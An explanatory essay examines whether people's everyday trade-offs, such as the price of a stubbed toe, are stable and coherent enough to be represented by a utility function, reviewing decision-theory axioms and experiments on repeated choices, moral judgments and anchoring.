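# Are everyday value trade-offs stable enough to anchor a utility function?

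## What does the claim say, and what is a utility function?

A utility function assigns each option a number so that the option a person prefers always has the higher number. Economists use utility functions to describe consumers, and decision theorists use them to define rational choice. People have long disputed whether a utility function could also describe what a human being values, and part of that dispute concerns ordinary choices. For example, a person offered one cent to stub a toe will refuse, while almost everyone would accept $1,000. If asked again next week, they will very probably give the same answers.

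Some people take plain, repeatable preferences like these as evidence that human values have a real structure that a utility function could describe. Others reply that people construct their preferences when asked, so there is little underlying structure to describe.

The essay *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* offers one account of what "real" could mean here. Harry Potter does not exist, but nobody could efficiently compress all the text and images about him without at least an implicit concept of him. On this account, a person's values are real to exactly the extent that one consistent valuation compactly represents the many reward signals to that person's brain. Values can therefore be more or less real, depending on how much one valuation can cover. Countless different valuations fit two answers about a toe, so those answers are evidence of structure only if a valuation that fits them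 also fits many other answers.

### A ranking, an exchange rate and an extension

The claim that the toe preference reflects real structure has three readings, and each demands more than the one before it.

On the weakest reading, the person has a stable ranking. A ranking covers only which of two options a person prefers, not by how much. It is stable if the person gives the same answer when asked again, or when asked in a different setting that shouldn't matter. In the toe example, the person prefers an untouched toe to a stub with one cent, and a stub with $1,000 to an untouched toe. These two rankings are easy to keep stable because the offers are so far apart. Someone whose minimum price for a stub was 50 cents on Monday and $400 on Tuesday would still give the same two answers on both days.

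A stable exchange rate requires more than stable rankings. An exchange rate is the amount of one good that exactly makes up for a given amount of a harm, in this case the price of a stubbed toe. An offer of exactly that price is the person's indifference point, where taking and refusing are equally good to them. If the price stays at $20 and the person prefers more money to less, they will accept any offer above $20 and refuse any offer below it, today and next week. But stable rankings don't imply a stable price, since the person with the wandering limit has stable rankings without one. The price also doesn't have to be exact. A steady range of $15 to $25 would rule out most of the prices that the two rankings allow.

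Extension means using a person's rankings and exchange rates in some cases to infer what they prefer in others. If someone wants $20 in return for stubbing a toe once, we can't tell from that price alone what they would want for two stubs, a jammed finger, or a one-in-a-thousand risk of a broken foot. Their price for one stub may stay at $20 all their life, whether they want $35 or $100 for two. Inferring the unknown prices from the known one takes a rule that connects them, and the rule has to be right about that person. Proposing a utility function for a person's values as a whole means claiming to have such a rule, because the function assigns a number to every option in its range, including options the person has never been asked about. A stable ranking is therefore rather weak evidence for a utility function of this kind.

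### Preferences and ordinal utility

Economists use "preference" more strictly than ordinary speakers do. The textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* defines preferences as subjective states that combine with beliefs to cause choices, and that rank whole states of affairs. People prefer coffee with their cereal at 7 a.m. and beer on a hot afternoon after mowing the lawn, so few simply prefer coffee to beer. Likewise, stubbing a toe at home on a free evening is a different state of affairs from stubbing it an hour before a race.

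Whether a person's preferences can be represented by a utility function depends mainly on two conditions, completeness and transitivity. Completeness requires that for any two options the person either prefers one or holds them exactly equal in value. Transitivity requires that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The chapter illustrates their role with a sheet of lined paper. Jill writes down a finite set of options, with better ones on higher rows and ties on the same row. Because her preferences are complete, every option has a row, and because they are transitive, no option has more than one. Any numbering of the rows that gives higher rows higher numbers is then a utility function for Jill.

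The sheet for the person with the toe ranks three options: a stubbed toe and $1,000, then an untouched toe and no money, then a stubbed toe and one cent. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 can represent this ranking, and so can 1,000, 2 and −7. Such numbers are ordinal, which means that they show only the order of the options and the gaps between them mean nothing. Utility in this sense is an option's place in a ranking, not a quantity of pleasure that the person tries to collect.

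When there are infinitely many options, such as all possible sums of money, the theorem also requires continuity. Roughly, a strict preference must survive a small enough change in either option. Helen, the chapter's example, violates this condition because she ranks cars by fuel efficiency and looks at acceleration only to break ties. A person who ranked options by pain first, and looked at money only to break ties, would violate it too. Their rankings could be complete, transitive and perfectly stable, but they would have no exchange rate between pain and money, because no sum would make up for the stub.

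By contrast, if the person who accepts $1,000 has complete, transitive and continuous preferences, and always prefers more money, there is exactly one price between one cent and $1,000 at which they are indifferent. To prove that such a price exists, we can divide the offers into two sets, those at least as good as an untouched toe and those at most as good. Completeness ensures that the two sets together cover the whole range from one cent to $1,000, and continuity ensures that each set includes its own boundary. Two such sets cannot cover an unbroken range without sharing a point, and that point is the price. This supports those who see structure in the toe example, because two trivial answers have produced an exchange rate. But the result comes mostly from the axioms, and the price exists only as long as they hold for that person. The proof also doesn't show that the price will be the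 same next week.

According to the same chapter, few economists think the axioms are universally true. Some regard them as a good approximation and violations as unsystematic noise, while many others use them as a point of comparison. Completeness is doubtful even as an ideal, since many philosophers hold that a rational person need not have a view on every pair of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry reports that most decision theorists accept a weaker demand, that it should be possible to fill the gaps in a person's preferences without breaking transitivity or any other rational requirement.

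### Two ways to ask for a price

Willingness to accept is the least money a person would take to bear a harm. Willingness to pay is the most they would give to avoid a harm or to get a good. The two have different starting points. With willingness to accept, the person has an uninjured toe and can agree to stub it for money, while with willingness to pay, they are going to stub it unless they pay to avoid it.

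If a person has one utility function, the price they would accept to suffer a small harm should nearly equal the price they would pay to avoid it. Take a person with $50,000 whose utility is the natural logarithm of their wealth, minus 0.0004 if they stub a toe. They would accept a stub for no less than $20.004 and pay at most $19.996 to avoid one, a gap of less than a cent. The essay *cake vs lack of cake*, which weighs a crêpe now against a headache later, depends on this equality. Someone who values a slice of cake at $3 should be willing to buy it or give it up for $3, as long as the stakes are small enough. This prediction about people could be false. If someone asked for $20 to accept a stub but would pay only $4 to avoid one, no ordinary utility function over wealth and toes could easily produce both figures, and it would be unclear which was the exchange rate.

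### How a gamble measures the size of a difference

Cardinal numbers show the relative size of differences as well as their order, so they can express the thought that a broken toe is much worse than a stubbed one, which ordinal numbers cannot. The economist Vilfredo Pareto argued that social scientists had no accurate way to measure pleasure on a cardinal scale and should confine themselves to order. Economists in the 1930s went further and tried to exclude cardinal utility altogether. It returned through the work of Frank Ramsey in 1926 and of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences traces this history.

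Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered preferences over gambles, which are sets of outcomes with known probabilities. They assumed that these preferences are complete and transitive. They also assumed continuity, which means that if a person prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is as good to them as B. Finally, they assumed independence, which means that if a person prefers A to B, they also prefer a gamble that includes A to the same gamble with B in place of A. For example, someone who would rather stub a toe than have a headache should also prefer a coin toss between a stubbed toe and a free lunch to one between a headache and the same lunch.

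Given these conditions, there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, meaning the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The preferences fix this function except for its zero and its unit. If u is such a function, then so is a × u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function is. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise differ only in zero and unit, so a rise in temperature that is twice another on one scale is also twice it on the other. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* presents the result as surprising, because preferences can seem too multifaceted for a single number and not everything converts easily into dollars.

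A person's choices between gambles can show how much worse a broken toe is for them than a stubbed one. Suppose an ordinary day has a utility of 100 and a day with a broken toe has a utility of 0. These two numbers are arbitrary and set the scale's zero and unit. The person chooses between a certain stubbed toe and a gamble that brings a broken toe with some probability and an ordinary day otherwise. They take the gamble if the risk is tiny and the stubbed toe if it is large. If they are indifferent when the risk is 2 percent, the utility of the stubbed toe is 0.98 × 100 + 0.02 × 0 = 98. The stubbed toe is then 2 points below an ordinary day and the broken toe is 100 points below, so the break is fifty times as bad. The ratio would be the same on a scale that put the ordinary day at 0 and the break at −500, because the stubbed toe would then be at −10.

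That fifty means only that a 1-in-50 chance of a break is as bad as a certain stub. It does not mean that fifty stubs are as bad as one break. *Pinpointing Utility* gives a similar example, rating a day spent as a whale 400 times as far above a normal day as a day with one small extra pleasure. A 1-in-400 chance of the whale day is then worth as much as the small pleasure for certain, but 400 of the small pleasures would not be worth the whale day, since anyone would tire of them long before. The ratio also need not hold for money. If avoiding a stub is worth $20, avoiding a break is worth $1,000 only if every extra dollar adds the same utility, and most people do not treat money in gambles that way.

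Some economists have doubted that the number measures anything outside gambles. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, recalls that Leonard Savage warned against confusing it with the older notion of utility without risk, and that Kenneth Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". In the toe example, we therefore need an argument beyond the theorem to infer how much injuries matter to a person from how that person gambles with them.

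The measurement also depends on independence, which many people violate. Camerer (1998), in *Bounded Rationality in Individual Decision Making*, reports that many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80 percent chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000. Let the utility of winning nothing be 0. The first preference implies that the utility of $3,000 is more than 0.8 times that of $4,000. The second implies that 0.25 times the utility of $3,000 is less than 0.2 times that of $4,000, so the utility of $3,000 is less than 0.8 times that of $4,000, which contradicts the first result. For someone with both preferences, the measured size of a difference changes with the probabilities the experimenter uses.

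How common this is depends on whether researchers analyze people as a group or individually. Camerer and David Harless pooled 23 data sets with more than 2,000 choices and found that expected utility described the whole group poorly when the gambles in a pair had different possible outcomes. Researchers who fitted theories to one person at a time usually found that expected utility was the best fit for a large minority. So the theorem may describe some people fairly well and others poorly.

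### Stable and coherent are different properties

A person's answers to different questions are coherent if one utility function could produce them all. They are stable if the person gives the same answer when asked the same question again. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* lists stability separately from completeness and transitivity, as a further assumption that economists make but mostly leave implicit. It also lists the assumption that preferences do not depend on context or framing, which it describes as "scarcely tenable even as an extreme idealization".

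Imagine a coffee drinker, Ruth, based on the opening example of *Money-Pump Arguments*. She cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and when she tastes no difference she prefers less sugar. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. Ruth has given these answers every morning for ten years, so she would get a perfect score on a test that measured only whether her answers stay the same. Yet no utility function fits her preferences, because the number for one lump would have to be higher than the number for two, which is higher than the number for three, which is higher than the number for one.

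Samuel has the opposite problem. On Monday he wants $5 to accept a stubbed toe, $10 for two and $2 for a jammed finger, and when he has to choose between the injuries he picks the finger, as his prices imply. On Tuesday he wants $80, $160 and $32, and still picks the finger. His answers are consistent within each day, but a utility function based on Monday's answers gets every Tuesday price wrong, though it still ranks the injuries correctly.

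Describing the options more finely can make both Samuel and Ruth consistent with a utility function. If a stub on Monday and a stub on Tuesday are different options, Samuel never changed his mind, and if "one lump when the alternative is two" differs from "one lump when the alternative is three", Ruth's preferences no longer form a circle. This is sometimes fair. A commenter on the post *Against utility functions* mentions someone who wants an orange after eating an apple and an apple after eating an orange, and nobody would call that confused. But if the method is always available, no behaviour could count against a utility function, and the claim that people have one becomes empty. The textbook chapter discusses the philosopher John Broome's solution, which is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The apple eater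 passes this test, but Samuel passes only if something about Tuesday gave him a reason to mind a stub sixteen times as much.

Repeating the toe example's offers of one cent and $1,000 tests stability only weakly. It hardly tests coherence, because almost the only incoherent way to answer is to accept the cent and refuse the $1,000.

### The dispute

The case for building a utility function on simple preferences starts with the harm that inconsistent preferences can cause. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay on why rational agents should have utility functions, describes someone with circular preferences among pizza toppings who pays to swap one pizza for another until they are back where they started, but poorer. Any consistent ordering of the toppings avoids this. Three toppings can be ordered in six such ways, and logic does not determine which to use, so the ordering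 has to come from simple preferences the person already has. Requiring those preferences to be consistent allows a utility function to represent them. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong made a similar argument in a Future of Life Institute interview, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). He called human values "contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined" but still proposed to construct a utility function from them.

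The post *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* states the opposing view just as bluntly. It grants that some enormously complex utility function could in principle model a person's preferences. But it objects that many other kinds of model could do so too, and that this one misleads intuition because it treats values as fixed and leaves out how people deliberate and why they waver. The post offers decision field theory as an alternative. In that theory, a person's attention shifts between the possible payoffs, evidence for each action accumulates, and the person acts when the total for one action crosses a threshold. The same person can then choose differently on two occasions. This example is less damaging to utility functions than it looks, because the post's version keeps the payoffs constant. Shifting attention could produce unstable answers from stable values, and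 a researcher who saw only the answers would have trouble telling this apart from a real change in values.

Defenders replied under the post that a much simpler utility function often predicts well enough. Microeconomists assume one when they predict that people will buy less of a good as its price rises, and they are usually right. The post's author agreed that the model can be a useful simplification in certain situations. A similar exchange followed *Against utility functions*, which argues that the idea makes people worse at reasoning about ethics. One commenter replied that any consistent ordering that respects probability must have the structure of a utility function, whether or not anyone finds it helpful. The author answered that people cannot know probabilities and utilities to arbitrary precision or compute them in time to act. That is true, and it is a problem for a person who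 tries to decide by calculating utilities, but not for an observer who uses a utility function to describe choices the person made in some other way.

Academic critics raise a different objection, that the goods in question may not share a scale. In work on models of judgment and choice, Walasek and Brown (2023) argue that there is no common currency of value, and that people can compare options only by a more specific standard that reflects their goals or current state. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which criticizes the use of preferences as targets for AI systems, objects that utility representations neglect the possible incommensurability of human values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) continues the argument and criticizes AI developers for substituting preferences for values. These critics can all accept that a person will refuse one cent for a stubbed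 toe and take $1,000, and perhaps even that a stubbed toe has a price, and still reject extending such rankings and prices to everything else the person cares about.

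## Do people give the same answer when asked the same question again?

People who face the same choice twice often answer differently the second time. Nearly everyone repeats their answer when one option is plainly better, but when the two options are close, between a seventh and a third of answers change, depending on the experiment.

### Small bets

In 1951 the statistician Frederick Mosteller and his colleague Philip Nogee published an experiment in which they repeatedly offered people the same bets. *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (1964) calls it perhaps the first laboratory measurement of utility. Butler, Isoni and colleagues (2013), in *Beyond choice*, reproduce the results for one participant. He could refuse the bet, or accept a two-thirds chance of winning a prize and a one-third chance of losing 5 cents. The prize ranged from 7 to 16 cents, and each prize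 came up 14 times. He refused every time at 7 cents and accepted every time at 16. Between 9 and 12 cents he sometimes accepted and sometimes refused the same bet, accepting more often as the prize rose.

This man switched from refusing the bet to accepting it over a range of prizes about 3 cents wide, not at a single prize. Mosteller and Nogee took his indifference point to be the prize he would accept half the time, which they estimated at 10.6 cents. The bet would have made him money on average at any prize above 2.5 cents, yet at 7 cents he refused it 14 times out of 14, as consistently as he accepted the larger prizes.

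### A model of noisy choice

Random-utility models describe this pattern. In such a model, a person compares the values of accepting and refusing each time they get an offer, but a random error distorts the comparison, and the error is new each time. Let d be the gap in value between accepting and refusing, and let s be the size of the noise. If the errors follow a logistic distribution, which has a bell shape much like the normal curve, the chance of accepting is

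1 / (1 + exp(−d/s)).

When d is zero, the person is at their indifference point and the chance is 50 percent. As d grows relative to s, the chance approaches 100 percent.

Suppose that a person's price for a stubbed toe is $4 and that s is $1. If someone offers $4.50, d is $0.50 and the person accepts 62 percent of the time. Two independent answers differ if the first is yes and the second no, or the other way round, which has a probability of 2 × 0.62 × 0.38, or 47 percent. Two tosses of a coin differ 50 percent of the time, so at this offer the person's answers are almost as changeable as coin tosses. They become much steadier as the offer moves away from $4:

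| Offer | Gap in value (d) | Chance of accepting | Chance that two answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | −$3.99 | 1.8% | 3.6% |
| $2.00 | −$2.00 | 12% | 21% |
| $4.00 | $0 | 50% | 50% |
| $4.50 | $0.50 | 62% | 47% |
| $7.00 | $3.00 | 95% | 9% |
| $20.00 | $16.00 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

The first row shows a weakness in this version of the model, since hardly anyone would stub a toe for a cent as often as one time in 55. This happens because s is the same number of dollars at every offer, and the problem disappears if d depends on the ratio of the offer to the price instead. Researchers often simplify in this way anyway. For example, Butler and colleagues note that John Hey and Chris Orme (1994) assumed equally variable noise for every pair of gambles when they fitted several theories to people's choices.

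### Does instability gather near indifference?

Under the model, people should change their answers mostly when the options are close in value. Agranov and Ortoleva's data in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2015) seem to support this, although the two researchers drew a different conclusion. They gave 80 students ten choices between two lotteries and asked each question three times, with other questions in between. Ninety percent of the students changed at least one answer.

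That figure counts anyone who changed their answer to even one of the ten questions. On six of the questions, one lottery was clearly better, and no more than 6 percent of students changed their answer to any one of them. One of these offered a choice between a sure 85 tokens and equal chances of 12, 14, 16 and 96 tokens. The other four questions had no obvious winner, and on each of them between 39 and 51 percent of students changed their answer. One of these offered a choice between even chances of 10 or 90 tokens and a lottery that paid between 32 and 56. When one of a student's three answers to a question differs from the other two, two of the three possible pairs of answers disagree. So on the hard questions, two answers from the same student differed 26 to 34 percent of the time.

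The experimenters then asked the students seven of the questions three times in a row, and told them in advance that they would. Still, 71 percent of the students changed at least one answer, again almost always on hard questions. They are very unlikely to have forgotten their first answer. They also did not deliberate again, since their second and third answers to hard questions took a median of 2 seconds, about the time needed to move the mouse. When asked why, 79 percent of those who had changed an answer said they did so on purpose, most often to spread their risk. Someone who deliberately picks each lottery some of the time may still have stable preferences, although some economists attribute such mixing to incomplete preferences.

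Agranov and Ortoleva concluded that deliberate mixing was the main cause of changed answers in their data. They also reported that the utility gap between the options explained little after controlling for whether a question was hard. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, reanalyzed the data and found a flaw in that second argument. The hard questions all had very small utility gaps and the easy ones had large gaps, with none in between. Controlling for difficulty therefore also controlled for nearly all the variation in the gap, so the gap could explain little more.

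To separate the two, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues ran an experiment with 57 pairs of lotteries. They used 20 pairs to estimate each participant's utility function and tested its predictions on the other 37, of which 30 had gaps of intermediate size. Participants were less consistent when the estimated gap was smaller. When the researchers analyzed only the seven pairs from the earlier experiment, the gap no longer had an effect but the label did, as expected given the flaw. The link between gap size and consistency isn't circular, because they estimated the utilities from different choices, and it is the strongest support for the model here.

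Participants could also hand the choice to a coin, which tested whether they were varying their answers on purpose. When the coin toss cost money, they used it only 4.5 percent of the time, and 165 out of 221 never did. How often people chose to randomize also didn't match how often their repeated answers varied. Some people do vary their answers on purpose, and that remains the natural explanation for changes when the same question is asked three times in a row. But it probably doesn't explain most of the changes when the repetitions are far apart.

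The size of the gap can't be the whole explanation either. One of Agranov and Ortoleva's questions offered a choice between a sure 17 tokens and an even chance of 17 or 18. The lottery is better by only half a token on average, or 2.5 cents, yet just 6 percent of students changed their answers. On one of the hard questions, the average payouts differed by 7.25 tokens, and 39 percent changed their answers. If every comparison were equally noisy, the question with the smaller difference should have produced more changes. It probably produced fewer because the lottery could never pay less than the sure amount, so students had no disadvantage to weigh. Much of the noise seems to come from weighing an advantage against a disadvantage, as people must when they trade off money against a sore toe.

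### Who should get the kidney?

Moral choices show a similar pattern. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices were repeated in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognize. The larger of the paper's two studies had usable data from 52 participants and showed each repeated choice twice per session.

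In one of the clear cases, the first patient would gain 20 years of life and be able to work 30 hours a week, while the second would gain 10 years and be unable to work. The first patient also had a healthier weight and a dependent. Participants chose the first patient 99.7 percent of the time. In one of the controversial cases, the first patient would gain 25 years rather than 20 and had two elderly dependents rather than one, but the second had waited longer and would be able to work 30 hours a week rather than 10. The answers split 63 to 37.

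The researchers measured stability as the share of a participant's answers that favored the patient they chose more often. In the larger study, stability averaged more than 99 percent for the clear cases and 86 to 88 percent for the controversial ones. Across both studies, they reported that about 10 to 18 percent of answers in controversial cases changed. The stability measure makes people look steadier than a simple retest would, because someone who answered by tossing a coin twenty times would still score about 59 percent on average. Given the reported averages and spread, two answers by the same person to a controversial case would differ roughly 20 percent of the time.

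Slower answers were less stable. In one controversial case, answers that went against a participant's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for answers that agreed with it. If carelessness had caused the inconsistent answers, they would more likely have been faster. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature and added up the weights to get a priority score for each patient. In the controversial cases, participants were more stable when the two patients' scores were further apart, with a rank correlation of 0.54. This test is partly circular, since the repeated answers helped determine the weights.

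They then fitted a separate statistical model to each session's answers and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. In the larger study, predictions matched for about 80 percent of pairs when the models came from the same participant in different sessions, and for about 73 percent when they came from different participants. People thus seemed to agree with their past selves only slightly more than with strangers, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The researchers compared different participants using models fitted to all of each person's sessions, but compared one participant's sessions using models fitted to single sessions, which contain much less data and so give rougher estimates. Even an imaginary participant who followed a fixed rule without mistakes reached only 89 percent agreement between sessions.

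### Noise or a change of mind?

People may change an answer by mistake or because their valuation has changed. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tried to separate the two in a larger kidney study. They analyzed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart. Each choice was between two patients who differed in up to eight features, and six choices appeared twice in every session. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the choice. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other.

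Stability was again linked to difficulty and response time. Answers were less stable when a participant's priority scores for the two patients were close, when the participant took more features into account, and when they took longer to decide. This time the researchers estimated the weights only from unrepeated choices, which removes the circularity. Their method measures the gap between the scores relative to the noise in a person's answers, which is the ratio d/s in the random-utility model. The result therefore supports the model, but it doesn't show whether the less stable participants had smaller gaps or more noise.

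To look for real change, Keswani and colleagues estimated each participant's weights separately for every session. They then split participants at the median by how stable their answers were, and again by how well the models from successive sessions agreed. Fifty-five people had relatively unstable answers but stable models, as noise around a fixed valuation would produce. Another 153 were relatively unstable on both measures, and the importance they gave to different features shifted considerably from session to session. The remaining 196 had relatively stable answers and tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been settling on what mattered most to them or just getting tired, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which from choices alone.

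These group sizes don't measure how common real change is, because a split at the median labels about half the people unstable however consistent everyone is. Noisy answers also produce noisy weights, so some of the 153 may just have answered less carefully than the rest. The timing of the changes is better evidence. Agreement between sessions declined as the interval grew, which wouldn't happen if all the changes were independent slips, but the correlation was only −0.12. For the 153, models trained on one session also tended to predict answers less well as time passed. Some people's valuations probably did shift within two weeks, but most of the instability doesn't look like a steady change of mind.

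Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked more directly whether people had reasons for changing their answers. They had 288 people rate, on a seven-point scale, whether someone should sacrifice one person to save others in each of six dilemmas, and repeated the questions six to eight days later. Almost half of the ratings changed, and 14 percent crossed the midpoint, switching between "should" and "should not". The share of reversals ranged from 8 percent, for a surgeon who could kill a patient for his organs, to 20 percent, for a woman who could divert poisonous gas from five workers towards one.

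In a third round, 16 percent of the participants said they had changed their mind about a dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it. These people accounted for only about a fifth of the reversals. The changes also tended not to last, whereas changes made for a reason should. Participants who had reversed a judgment between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of reversing between the second and third. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong take this as evidence that reasons did not drive most changes. The random-utility model also predicts repeated reversals, since someone close to indifference about a dilemma will keep switching.

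The size of the reversals fits the model less well. A rating can cross the midpoint by moving two points, from 3 to 5, but the average reversal was 3.56 points. Many participants went from a fairly firm yes to a fairly firm no. If the ratings measure the gap in value, the noise must be very large. Alternatively, people may first settle on an answer and then rate it with confidence, whichever answer it is.

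The dilemmas are far-fetched, but that doesn't seem to be why people wavered. Rehren's *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* found that answers to two general questionnaires about morality were about as stable as answers to the dilemmas. Answers can also change in less than a week. The trade news site PPC Land reports experiments by the researchers Jenke and King, who repeated a question within a single survey after a few unrelated ones. Roughly a quarter of respondents gave a different answer.

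### Stable rankings and an uncertain price

This evidence suggests that the two rankings in the toe example should be stable, because people rarely change their answers to such lopsided questions. The experiments involved small bets, lotteries and kidneys rather than toes, but the same pattern appeared in all three. Thousands of answers to the clear kidney cases barely varied, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that people have no stable preferences at all.

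But a stable ranking of options that are far apart in value isn't enough, because a utility function also ranks options that are close in value, and people often contradict themselves when choosing between those. For close pairs, a researcher can at most record how often a person prefers each option. In the random-utility model, these frequencies show how large the difference in value is compared with the noise. Under that model, a person can have a stable ranking of two close options without always choosing the higher-ranked one.

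The two stable answers fit almost any price between one cent and $1,000, so they don't determine the exchange rate. A researcher has to make offers near the price to find it, but answers to those offers are the least stable. If s is $1, a hundred independent answers to offers close to $4 would locate the price with a standard error of about 20 cents. A hundred acceptances at $20 would show only that the price is well below $20. Boerstler and colleagues point out the same problem with kidneys, where the difficult cases reveal most about how a participant decides but produce the least reliable answers.

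So a person's answers can change even if their exchange rate is stable. Mosteller and Nogee's participant wavered only between 9 and 12 cents, a fairly narrow range around 10.6, but other ranges may be much wider. In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva kept one option fixed, varied the other and let people randomize between them. Most participants chose to randomize on most questions, over ranges of value that the researchers describe as "very large".

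Even a precise estimate of the 50 percent point would not prove that a person's price is stable. One person might have a fixed price of $4 but make random errors with an s of $1. Another might make no errors but have a price that changes from day to day, following a logistic distribution with the same centre and spread. If a researcher makes each of them one offer a day, both have the same chance of accepting any given offer, such as 62 percent for $4.50. The researcher could tell them apart by making several offers on the same day. If the second person's price that day is $5, they will refuse any offer below $5 and accept any offer above it, while the first person may accept $4.50 and then refuse $5.50.

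## Does a small pain have a stable price?

Another way to tell random errors from a changing price is to change something that doesn't affect how much the pain hurts and see whether the price moves. Random errors should cancel out across a large group, so if the price is stable, the group's average should stay the same. Experimenters have tried this with loud noises, electric shocks and a foul drink. In most of the experiments the average moved, sometimes by half or more, although people still asked for more money to bear worse pains.

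### An annoying sound and an irrelevant number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) made the best-known attempts to price a small pain in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, where they had people price an annoying sound. Such a sound suits the purpose because it has no market price to remember, people can hear a sample before they price it, and it stays about equally unpleasant when repeated. In Experiment 2, 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, nearly all of them students, listened through headphones to 30 seconds of a high-pitched scream. Beforehand, one group read that they would be asked whether they would hear it again for 10 cents. Another group read the same question with 50 cents, and the rest saw no figure. The question was hypothetical, and the figure gave them no information about the sound, which they were about to hear for themselves. Psychologists call such a number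 an anchor because it may pull a later valuation towards it.

Participants then stated the least money they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Each duration came up three times, so each participant gave nine prices. After each price, they answered on the computer whether they would listen for 5 cents less or 5 cents more, and anyone whose answers didn't fit their price had to reconsider it.

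People have a reason to overstate their price when they hope to be paid. The experimenters removed this incentive with a random-price procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak devised in the 1960s. The participant names a price, and the computer draws another at random. If the computer's price is higher, the participant hears the sound and receives that price, and if it is lower, they hear nothing and receive nothing. The stated price therefore affects only whether the deal goes ahead, not how much the participant receives for hearing the sound.

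Suppose someone's true minimum is 40 cents. If they say 60 and the computer draws 50, they miss a deal that would have left them 10 cents better off. If they say 25 and the computer draws 30, they have to hear the sound for 10 cents less than their minimum. In general, a deal at a random price r is worth r − v to someone whose true minimum is v. By stating v, they accept every deal with a positive value and reject every deal with a negative one, so no other statement can do better.

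Participants did best by stating their true minimum, but misstating it lost them little. The computer drew prices between 5 and 100 cents, with low ones more common. If their frequency fell linearly, someone whose true minimum was 40 cents but who said 60 would lose only about 2 cents per trial on average. So someone unsure of their own price would have had little reason to think hard about it.

The average price was 40 cents after the 10-cent anchor and 60 cents after the 50-cent anchor. Without an anchor it was 44 cents, which was not significantly different from the low-anchor price, so the high anchor accounted for nearly all of the difference. People in the high-anchor group also lost more deals by asking too much, so they heard an average of 2.8 sounds, compared with 4.5 in the low-anchor group.

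The gap persisted as participants gained experience. Prices fell somewhat in all groups after the first three trials, but those who had seen 50 cents were still asking for more at the end. The prices also looked sensible relative to one another. Participants asked on average for 28 cents for 10 seconds, 49 for 30 seconds and 66 for a minute, and the ratios between these prices were about the same whichever anchor a person had seen. Someone who saw only one group's prices would have had no reason to suspect that an irrelevant number had influenced them.

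### Larger stakes and an auction

Experiment 3 addressed the worries that participants might have taken the anchor as a hint, for example about the risk to their hearing, or might not have cared about a few cents. Ninety students turned the first three digits of their social security numbers into a sum between $0 and $9.99 and said whether they would hear the sound again for that sum. The sounds were ten times as long as before and the payments ten times as large, so the same proportional mistake would cost about 20 cents rather than 2. People with numbers above the median still asked for $5.76 on average, while those below it asked for $3.55.

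The order of the sounds also affected the prices. Participants who started with the 100-second sound asked for $3.78, then $5.56 for 300 seconds and $7.15 for 600. Those who started with the 600-second sound asked for $5.16, then $3.65 for 300 seconds and $2.01 for 100. The second group's first price was only 37 percent higher than the first group's, for a sound six times as long. Both groups asked for more money for longer sounds, but the group that started with the shortest sound asked for more at every duration.

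In Experiment 4, Ariely and colleagues replaced the random price with an auction, to see whether a market would correct the prices. In groups of six to eight, 53 students bid for the chance to hear the sound. The three lowest bidders heard it and received the amount of the fourth-lowest bid. These were the average bids:

| Length of the sound | After a 10-cent anchor | After a $1 anchor |
|---|---|---|
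| 10 seconds | $0.24 | $0.47 |
| 30 seconds | $0.38 | $1.32 |
| 60 seconds | $0.67 | $2.11 |

Bids within each group grew more alike over nine rounds, but the low-anchor group's bids did not move closer to the high-anchor group's. Everyone in a group had seen the same anchor, so other people's bids could only reinforce its effect.

The table also gives some reason to doubt that relative prices are fully stable. A minute of the sound cost 2.8 times as much as ten seconds after the low anchor, and 4.5 times as much after the high anchor. These figures are rough, because the sample is small and they are ratios of averages, but they suggest that the order of the prices is more stable than their ratios. The anchor may change how people trade off two lengths of the same sound, as well as how they trade the sound against money.

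### Does the anchor change how bad the sound seems?

A high anchor might make people find the sound worse, or it might only raise the price they put on it. To find out which, the experimenters asked participants in Experiment 3 to rank 300 seconds of the sound among ten other annoyances. On average it came second, after missing a bus by a few seconds and just ahead of accidentally buying spoiled milk. The anchor had no detectable effect on this ranking. With 90 participants, the experiment could have missed a weak effect, but probably not one as strong as the effect on prices.

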